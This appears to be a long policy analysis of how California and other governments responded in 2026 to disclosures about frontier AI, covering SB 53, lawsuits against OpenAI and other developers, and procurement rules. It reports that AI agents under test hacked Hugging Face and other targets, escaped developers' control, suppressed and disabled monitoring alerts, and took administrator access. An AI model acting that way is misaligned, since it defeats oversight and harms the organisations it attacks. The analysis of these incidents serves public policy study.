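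The ideas had been proposed before. SB 1047 had included a way to shut models down, and an early version of SB 53 had included outside audits. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would have created an independent state commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies. The disclosures changed which of these ideas politicians were willing to support. Similarly, safety investigators had recommended automatic train control for decades before the Chatsworth collision led Congress to require it.

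### What would have happened without SB 53?

The attack would almost certainly have become public anyway, because Hugging Face discovered it and SB 53 neither required nor prohibited the company from disclosing it. OpenAI would probably have come forward too, since the law had not required it to. Newsom and the Legislature would then have faced much the same pressure.

SB 53 gave legislators a definition to amend, an office to strengthen and a set of documents for outsiders to verify. It also failed in a specific and public way. After an official testified that hundreds of agents could attack a company without triggering a report, legislators knew which clause to fix, and Newsom asked for that change five and a half weeks later. Without the law, California would probably have been debating new rules in December 2026 anyway, but legislators might have spent the preceding months arguing about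 where to begin.

SB 53 may have delayed stronger regulation. If Newsom had vetoed it in 2025, supporters of regulation might have put more effort into the ballot measure or a stricter bill, and California might have had a regulator with real powers sooner. Nothing that happened in 2026 rules this out, although Newsom's earlier veto suggests he would not have signed a stricter bill before the attack.

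Those who defend SB 53 as a source of evidence are therefore only partly right. Information did move politicians towards stronger laws within months. But the law contributed mainly by exposing its own gaps, whereas Ziosi and co-authors describe a system in which companies' disclosures inform later policy. The defenders can fairly reply that Cal OES has not yet published its first yearly summary, so legislators have hardly begun to use that evidence.

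### Congress and the president

States have filled this role because Congress has not passed a comparable law. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced models to a federal evaluation programme before release, but it has not become law. Newsom wrote in his September order that federal action was "not forthcoming", and in November he urged Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

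Some federal politicians have instead tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, President Trump's spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation, which Government Technology noted was still under consideration when Newsom's working group published its final report. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

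Trump's statements on AI regulation in November 2026 were mixed. Early in the month, he said he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19, the day after California published its report, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

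This leaves California free to act for now, but it makes state legislation a less reliable way to act on early warnings. A federal law that overrode the states could cancel both SB 53 and any later laws the Legislature bases on it. The evidence would still be available, but only Congress could then use it to write new rules for developers.

### Laws compared with open models

California moved fast by legislative standards. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect 94 days later. After the July attack, the state produced a full set of recommendations in 120 days and the first bills in 139.

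A California law passed in a regular session normally takes effect on the following January 1. If Becerra signs a bill in the autumn of 2027, it will apply from January 1, 2028, 529 days after OpenAI's announcement. Legislators can make a bill take effect immediately, but this requires a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly. SB 813 got 53 votes there, one fewer than that, even though only four members opposed it.

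Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. If the lag is eight months, anyone could download a model that matches GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, by about March 2027. A law passed on the normal schedule would arrive about nine months after that. An urgent bill signed in February would arrive just in time, but the state would not yet have published its criteria for verifiers, which are due in May.

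A new law would still apply to closed models released after it took effect, and those may be more dangerous than anything available in 2026. Legislators who respond to a warning are therefore mostly protecting people from later models. To protect people from the capability that prompted the warning, somebody has to act under existing law or prepare defences without waiting for a new one.

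## Can courts act on what developers disclose?

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a court to make OpenAI change how it develops its models. He relied on a statute against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, both much older than AI, so he did not have to wait for a new law. If a judge agrees with him, the court could order OpenAI to make changes that Cal OES has no power to order.

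### How a disclosure becomes evidence

A developer that has published a description of a dangerous behaviour can hardly deny knowing about it. The description also makes harm from that behaviour foreseeable, and negligence law generally holds people responsible only for harm that a reasonable person could have anticipated. If the developer promised safeguards and did not provide them, the promise may count as deception.

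Plaintiffs in other industries have usually had to work to obtain this kind of evidence. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes two trials of Meta, in New Mexico and California. The New Mexico jury saw internal documents and employee warnings that the company had disregarded, and the California jury awarded punitive damages. AI developers publish some similar material themselves, and the article cites OpenAI's system card as possible evidence in a separate case involving the insurer Nippon Life.

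Public statements are especially useful to a plaintiff who does not yet have inside information. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the state's Attorney General claimed personal knowledge of the company's public statements and alleged everything else only "upon information and belief". The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental-control page, according to University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026).

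California has sued over broken security promises before. In *People v. Illuminate Education, Inc*, its Attorney General sued an education company after a breach that affected 49 school districts and millions of students. The company had publicly promised reasonable security, so the state added unfair-competition and false-advertising claims to those under its privacy laws. SB 53 could make such cases easier to bring against AI developers, because it requires large developers to publish commitments that a cautious company might otherwise have kept private.

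### California's case against OpenAI

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said. This makes the claim much easier to prove than ordinary fraud.

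A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public has a right to, such as clean air or an open road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a nuisance because it endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The California Attorney General's complaint cites both OpenAI's warnings and its safety assurances. The company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the state's argument that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable". Without those warnings, OpenAI could have argued more easily that it did not see the attack coming. OpenAI had also assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The state calls these assurances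 misleading, and would have found it hard to allege deception without them. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

Bonta also cites what OpenAI published after July. In early October, according to Boone, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both publications help the state argue that the danger continues, though neither proves what OpenAI knew before the attack. Continuing danger matters because courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm, not to punish past conduct. The complaint lists further attacks that came to light after July, on code databases, public information websites and foreign health databases.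 In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

The state wants an injunction, civil penalties and abatement, which means making a defendant remove a nuisance. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. A judge could, for instance, forbid OpenAI to test hacking models on systems with any route to the internet. Such an order would give the court control over how a developer works, even if every model stayed on sale.

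The lawsuit is partly an attempt to get more information. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that the company obstructed the investigation. If it is true, the state learned little that wasn't already public despite its subpoena power, apart from OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. In a lawsuit, the state can question employees under oath and ask the judge to order the company to produce documents.

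OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The first point has some support. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions to the model, to keep test models under control.

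Following common practice is a weak defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Many other tugs also lacked them, but the court said a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

OpenAI has better arguments. It could say that words like "robust" are too vague to deceive anyone, or that it has since fixed the problem, leaving nothing to forbid. The law on AI is also unsettled. In an earlier case, plaintiffs used the Unfair Competition Law to argue that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) said the case presented untested theories.

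Bonta may have a firmer basis for some of his demands. He signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025, when he cleared its corporate restructuring, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Because the restructuring was unusual, the state cannot count on having similar agreements with other developers.

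The case has barely started, and no court had ruled on the allegations by November 23. That day, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta had written in his newsletter on November 22 that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety".

### What SB 53 contributes

SB 53 does not appear on the complaint's title page or in the opening paragraphs, which summarise the state's argument. It could still come in indirectly, because the state can use a breach of SB 53 to show that a business practice is unlawful under the law it is suing on. OpenAI's missing risk ratings would be an obvious candidate for such a breach.

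Bonta could do more under the older laws than under SB 53. Cal OES had already said that the attack did not have to be reported, and SB 53 provides for fines but not for an order to change how a company tests its models. The Unfair Competition Law allows such an order. Its penalties are capped at $2,500 per violation, so the state would need at least 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53, but courts can count a large number of violations in a single case. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

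Most of the evidence in the complaint's opening pages also seems to have come from elsewhere: Hugging Face's discovery of the attack, OpenAI's publications and its answers to subpoenas. Bonta would probably have sued without SB 53. The law may still help him if the promises OpenAI broke turn out to include those in its published framework.

Private plaintiffs cannot sue for SB 53's penalties or obtain the confidential reports through public records requests, but Cal OES can pass incident reports to Attorney General Bonta's office.

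Neither barrier is necessarily complete. The California Supreme Court held in 1998 that a private plaintiff could use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce a statute that gave private parties no right to sue. It is unclear whether this works for SB 53, and since 2004 the plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The public records exemption restricts what people can request from the state, but it does not clearly prevent a judge from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy of a report. However, a victim must know enough to bring a case before asking for documents, and a confidential warning does not give them that knowledge.

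### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, four days before Bonta sued, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. The four nonprofits' request is far more drastic than Bonta's. They want to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on that date, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want a separate order to stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable ones.

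Both suits use the Unfair Competition Law and the idea of public nuisance, but California says that OpenAI's reassurances were false, while the nonprofits say that the industry's warnings are true. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, summarises those warnings and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

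Some of the quotations are weak evidence because they are opinions about the future of AI and do not show that any particular model is dangerous. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

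A statement from Anthropic's share-offering documents is more useful to the plaintiffs. The company wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks and punishes false statements, so a court may take the statement more seriously than an interview. Anthropic filed the documents on November 10, and the nonprofits used them in court two days later. Compulsory disclosure can therefore supply material for a lawsuit within days, though this disclosure was required by securities law rather than SB 53.

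The nonprofits do not have to prove that anybody was deceived, but they have to show that developing the models is itself illegal. They name five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- building AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in most or all fields;
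- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that are able to get out of their developers' control.

The advocacy groups must also show a loss of their own. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This may be enough, since the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

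The larger obstacle is that California judges can decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and freezing the main products of five companies would be a huge policy decision. The companies can also argue that the Legislature chose disclosure over a ban, though that argument is weakened by a 1999 ruling from the state's Supreme Court that legislators do not permit a practice merely by failing to forbid it. A complete freeze still looks very unlikely. An order about hacking or escapes is more plausible, because a person who broke into the same computers would be committing a crime.

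Florida had already asked for a partial halt. On September 28 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. His underlying case concerns claims that ChatGPT spurred young people to crime and violence, so it rests more on harm to users than on catastrophic risk.

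| | California | Four nonprofits | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | November 16, 2026 | November 12, 2026 | June 2026; temporary order requested September 28 |
| Defendants | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | OpenAI and Sam Altman |
| Order sought | Changes to OpenAI's practices, penalties, surrender of profits | No models beyond November 2026 capability; no research run by AI | No new models without third-party guardrails; no ChatGPT for minors |
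| Latest reported position | No ruling by November 23 | No ruling by November 13 | Request pending on November 13 |

### How quickly could a court act?

A final judgment usually takes years. Santa Clara County began a public-nuisance case over lead paint in 2000, other California cities and counties joined it, and the manufacturers settled for $305 million in 2019. California's case against Johnson & Johnson took nearly six years from filing to the appeal ruling. Illuminate Education settled with three states in November 2025 over a breach that happened around the start of 2022. If the open-weight lag is eight months, a case about an AI model that took as long as any of these would end long after anyone could download an equivalent model.

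A preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues, can come much sooner. If a public authority is likely to win under a law that provides for injunctions, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. California and three of its cities sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020 for treating drivers as contractors, and 97 days later a judge ordered the companies to stop. But the order never took effect, because an appeals court suspended it and voters then exempted the companies from the law.

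Florida's request had been pending for 46 days by November 13. OpenAI was also fighting to keep the case away from a state jury, according to *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* in Tom's Hardware. Disputes about which court should hear a case can add months.

Florida's request for a court order cannot have caused OpenAI's training pause, which began eight days earlier. Bot Mutiny, relaying a Reuters report, says that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing. But OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), dates the pause from September 20 to October 1 and attributes it to a research model that gained limited internet access.

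A settlement may be the most realistic way for a court case to give the state continuing control. In 2012 Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission over broken privacy promises and agreed to outside privacy audits for 20 years. The commission fined it $5 billion in 2019 for violating that agreement. A similar settlement with OpenAI could require the independent checks that legislators removed from SB 53, but it would bind only OpenAI. The Facebook case also suggests that a company under such an order may still break it.

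### Would companies write less down?

Bonta is using OpenAI's own safety research against it. If OpenAI had kept its October and November findings private, the state would have had less to quote. This gives developers' lawyers a reason to advise publishing less, and perhaps to discourage engineers from recording their worries at all.

AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down, or "pace the frontier", which the users call an illegal restraint on competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The nonprofits are suing the same four companies for failing to stop.

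Nobody has measured this effect among AI developers, but there is good evidence of it in cybersecurity. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations, in case the document ended up in court. This made it harder for the company itself to learn from the breach. An AI developer that investigated a loss of control this way would have little to tell the state and might repeat the mistake.

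Fear of liability can discourage companies from disclosing. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring some documents and penalising false ones, but a company can comply with a short, bland report. The most useful disclosures of 2026, including Anthropic's review of its test logs, were voluntary, and fear of liability is most likely to stop voluntary disclosures.

A jury may also punish a company more harshly for hiding a danger than for admitting it, and the Meta trials show how damaging hidden warnings can be. There is some evidence from medicine that candour reduces legal claims. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits after the University of Michigan's hospitals began to admit errors and offer compensation. Claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the policy may explain only part of the drop. A hospital also deals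 with a few identifiable patients per error, whereas an AI developer could face claims from thousands of strangers.

A more direct approach is to bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them obtain the underlying facts. Congress did this in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Plaintiffs cannot use a company's report to the government, or any document written solely to prepare it, as evidence, but they can still obtain the company's ordinary records. The National Transportation Safety Board's final accident reports are also inadmissible in suits for damages. Schwarcz and his co-authors propose that the law keep breach investigations confidential and, in return, require companies to disclose specific technical evidence.

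SB 53 offers much less protection. Its good-faith exception shields a company from the law's own penalties for a misleading statement, but not from a claim under another law. California could extend protection of the 2022 kind to incident reports and internal-use summaries. Plaintiffs would lose little, because they cannot see these documents now. The state should not extend that protection to published frameworks and transparency reports, because a company could then break its public promises without facing a deception claim.

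### Open models and missing defendants

California's case is fairly favourable to the plaintiff because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, ran the test itself and had made many public promises. A plaintiff would probably have a harder case if a foreign laboratory published a model's weights, an anonymous user removed the safeguards and uploaded the altered copy, and a third person used it to attack a hospital.

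The hospital would struggle to find anyone worth suing. It may never identify the attacker or the person who altered the model. A California court may lack jurisdiction over a laboratory that only posted files online from abroad, and even if the court ruled against the laboratory, its home country might not enforce the judgment.

The legal claims are weaker too. A laboratory that promised nothing about safety has not deceived anyone. It can also argue that the alteration caused the harm, although this defence loses force as more people learn that safeguards are removed from open-weight models. If the laboratory had published tests showing how easily users can remove them, the hospital could use those tests against this defence. Nuisance law fits less well than it does in OpenAI's case, because the laboratory supplied a tool and did not carry out the attack. California's courts held lead-paint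 manufacturers responsible because they had promoted paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger, and few laboratories promote their models for use in attacks.

Even a complete victory would leave the copies in circulation, because an injunction binds the defendant and those acting with it, not everyone who has downloaded the model. The nonprofits' suit is also limited because all five defendants are American. An order freezing their models at the level of November 2026 would leave foreign developers free to catch up and publish the weights.

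Liability could still influence American companies that publish model weights. Courts can reach their assets, so these companies may think harder about the next release.

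## Can governments use their buying power instead?

A government can still decline to run a model that anyone can download, even though a court can't recall it. It can also refuse a product, or make the seller promise safeguards in the contract, without any new regulatory law. If the seller breaks the promise, the government can stop paying or cancel the contract. A seller that lies to win the contract may also be sued for up to three times the government's losses under federal and California laws against false claims for public money.

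A contract could fill some of the gaps in SB 53. California could refuse to buy from any AI company that does not agree to report every escape from a test environment within 48 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt, and to open its logs to an outside verifier.

This route might also survive a federal law that overrode state AI rules. American courts let a state choose its suppliers much as a private firm would, even where federal law forbids the state to regulate. But in 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because the state was in effect using its purchases to enforce that law. A condition about the model California is buying would therefore be legally safer than a boycott of a developer for its conduct elsewhere.

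### California's order on AI purchasing

Newsom signed an executive order on AI purchasing on March 30, 2026, almost four months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave the state's purchasing and technology departments 120 days to recommend new certifications, in which companies seeking state business would "attest to and explain" their safeguards. The certifications would cover public safety, among other subjects, but in an announcement carried by California Newswire, the governor's office singled out illegal content, biased models and violations of civil rights and free speech. None of these is a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines the term.

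The order has limited legal force. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls it "legally modest" because it asks only for recommendations that the state may later put into its contracts. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order doesn't direct agencies to review existing contracts. If alarming news came out about a model an agency was already using, the order wouldn't require the agency to reconsider using it.

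The recommendations were due by July 28. In the preamble to his September order on AI safety, the Governor of California listed several guidelines and reports from his 2023 order on AI, but for N-5-26 he described only the instruction. So the certifications were probably not yet in use.

If the state does adopt them, they will have the same weakness as the frameworks that SB 53 requires, which is that companies describe their own safeguards. But while Cal OES officials can do nothing about a framework they find unconvincing, a purchasing officer with the same doubts can buy from another company.

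### Federal contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, published a draft AI clause on March 6, 2026. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) says the clause would have required contractors to identify every AI system they used in the work. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) adds that it would have overridden the seller's terms of service, including terms the government had already accepted. Developers use those terms to forbid dangerous uses of their models, so a buyer with enough bargaining power can remove safeguards as well as demand them.

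Contractors objected, and GSA issued a narrower version on June 17. It applies only where a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, processes government data under a GSA contract, according to PilieroMazza. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other concessions, including an exception for trade secrets and a chance for the contractor to fix a breach before losing the contract. *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reported that contractors had until August 3 to comment. The revised clause is mainly about protecting the government's data, and would give an agency little information about whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

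The federal government has gone further with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying from the company and to remove its products from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. An agency can ask the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for an exception if, for example, removal would disrupt critical work. The order became public on October 19, 87 days after it was issued, and DHS published it in the Federal Register the next day. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) drew attention to the notice on October 21.

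DHS said it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's AI because Chinese authorities could obtain data typed into the company's applications, the models might contain malware or other weaknesses, and the company's iPhone app had serious security flaws (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). It relied on DeepSeek's privacy policy, a congressional report and a security firm's analysis of the app, not on anything DeepSeek had disclosed about dangerous capabilities.

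A safety disclosure could lead to the same kind of order. The 2018 law behind such orders set up a council that reviews suppliers and recommends which to exclude. Anyone inside or outside the federal government can refer a product to the council as a national security risk, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Cal OES may pass incident reports to the federal government, so it could send one to the council. But the government did not issue its first order under the law until 2025.

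Governments can act much faster when one executive can make the decision. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, and by mid-February the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had all restricted it, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The federal order for civilian agencies took about 18 months, but it didn't need a new statute either. Congress had not yet passed a wider ban, the No Adversarial AI Act, when DHS's order became public. According to MeriTalk, that bill would keep models from China and other foreign adversaries out of federal agencies unless Congress and the White House budget office had approved them.

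### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, want to use federal contracts against Chinese open-weight models more generally. They published their findings on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and held classified briefings and closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. They found that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

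*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports on 12 recommendations, which include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The government could keep the models out of contract work by changing its contracts. It would usually need regulatory authority to keep them out of critical infrastructure, because private companies own much of that infrastructure and may not be federal contractors.

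The chairs compare Chinese AI with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms manufacturers. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The carriers had little reason to act on the warning, because they would have paid the whole cost of more expensive equipment while most of the benefit went to national security.

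Smalley summarises the chairs as warning that entrenched Chinese models would take several years and billions of dollars to remove. In their foreword, the chairs give those figures for the earlier hardware, and write that replacing products derived from an AI model "can take months of work". Months seems more plausible, since replacing a model doesn't require physical work on towers. Finding the model may be harder than replacing it, because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy without knowing where the model came from.

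A purchasing ban works only to the extent that the government knows which AI models its suppliers use. The chairs acknowledge that much use of Chinese models is hard to track, and they recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This list would help buyers directly because they would have it before choosing a product.

The chairs' case is also partly commercial. They want the government to help build an American alternative, and they accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by harvesting their outputs. A model can threaten American companies commercially without being more dangerous than their own models, so a ban based on nationality is a poor substitute for one based on tests.

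| Measure | Position | Main concern | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Executive Order N-5-26 | Recommendations due July 28, 2026 | Public safety, illegal content, bias, civil rights | Companies seeking new state contracts, if the state adopts the certifications |
| GSA's contract clause | Revised draft; comments closed August 3, 2026 | Government data | Contractors whose language models process that data |
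| DHS's DeepSeek order | Issued July 24, 2026 | Data reaching China, security flaws | Federal civilian agencies, and companies selling to them |
| House chairs' proposal | Recommended November 20, 2026 | Dependence on China, security | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure |

Officials took these measures because they were worried about other things, not because a developer had itself reported a dangerous capability. Defenders of disclosure expect it to inform purchasing, and nothing prevents it from doing so.

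### How much does a developer need the government?

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to several AI companies, including Anthropic. By February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. The full $200 million, paid in a single year, would have been less than 1.5 percent of that. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1. They evidently wanted the government as a customer for reasons other than immediate revenue, such as prestige or later business, which gives officials more leverage than the revenue alone would. Even so, a developer seems unlikely to abandon its best model to keep one contract. California's state government buys less than the federal government and would have even less influence.

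Contract terms also normally protect only the customer who negotiated them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold special versions of their products to government since 2025, so a developer could add a safeguard to the government's version and leave it out of the versions used by hospitals or teenagers.

Standards that governments set for their own purchases sometimes spread to the wider market. In 1964 Congress told GSA to set safety standards for the cars that federal agencies bought. Manufacturers began fitting many of the same features to ordinary cars, partly because separate production lines are expensive, and regulators later drew on GSA's standards when they wrote the first rules for all new cars, which took effect in 1968. AI companies can vary a product far more cheaply than carmakers can, so governments would get the widest effect from conditions on how a developer works rather than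 on the version it sells them. For example, an outside audit of how a developer contains its models during training would benefit every customer, because all the versions come out of the same laboratory.

A government can also make demands about the rest of a supplier's business. Under a 2018 law, federal agencies may not contract with companies that rely on Huawei or ZTE equipment, even if the companies use it only for work unrelated to the contract. A similar rule on AI models would reach many large companies. Most rules on DeepSeek are narrower. One state's 2025 order, described by Inside Global Tech, bars contractors from using it on the state's equipment and networks but lets them use it on their own. The federal order doesn't restrict private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

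### Buying power used against safeguards

A government that buys AI may not want a safer product. In late February 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the department could use the company's models. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The label is more often applied to suppliers that a foreign government might control.

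The department had a reasonable argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces operate within the law. It could have acted on that argument by buying from another supplier. The label went further by putting pressure on other defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's models. Early court rulings were mixed. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

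This was the purchasing decision of 2026 most closely connected to a developer's safety policy, and the government penalised the company for keeping its restrictions. GSA published its first draft clause days later, after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Other developers could reasonably conclude that they might lose federal business if they publish strict limits. That would discourage the kind of commitment that SB 53 makes enforceable.

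California responded through its own purchasing. According to *California’s AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026), Newsom ordered the state's security chief in March to review federal supply-chain designations, so that the state would not have to drop a supplier just because the federal government had. Ground News' *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* includes both coverage that links this provision to the Anthropic dispute and a commentary that attacks the order as a blueprint for censorship.

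The critics' worry has some basis, because a state that certifies models as unbiased has to decide what counts as bias. President Trump had already taken a similar step from the other political side in July 2025, when he signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A company that sells to both governments may have to satisfy two opposed ideas of neutrality, and neither would reduce its models' ability to hack a bank. Tying purchases to published tests and independent audits would leave officials less room to reward their allies, though they would still choose the tests.

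### Suppliers and criminals

Bans on buying a model protect the government from faults in the model itself, such as hidden malware or data transfers abroad, but don't protect anyone from other people who use the model as a weapon. The House chairs describe both dangers, but their proposed limits on contractors and infrastructure would address only the first.

The second may be growing faster. The chairs report that in September 2026 an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company already under US export restrictions, and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

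South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over concerns about data collection and leaks. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the chairs, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The restriction may well have protected the government's own files, but it could not have stopped the attacker, who did not need the government's business and could download the model for free.

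## Did warnings help defenders prepare?

Supporters of early warning count defensive preparation among its benefits because a bank can repair its own systems even if it can't keep an open model away from attackers. Some software makers got time to prepare in April 2026, when Anthropic gave them a powerful hacking model before selling anything like it. Attacks carried out with AI rose sharply between then and December, when governments responded to discoveries by AI companies by urging a faster move to new encryption.

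### A head start for selected defenders

On April 7, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It kept the model off the market and shared it with about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describe how others got access later. Defenders' head start shrank or ended in September, when Zhipu's open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview in the test that the House chairs reported.

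| Who got access | From | Time before a comparable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 makers and maintainers of critical software | April 7, 2026 | About five months |
| About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many in power, water and health care | June 2 | About three months |
| Business customers, who could have the successor model, Mythos 5, scan their code | August 21 | A few weeks |

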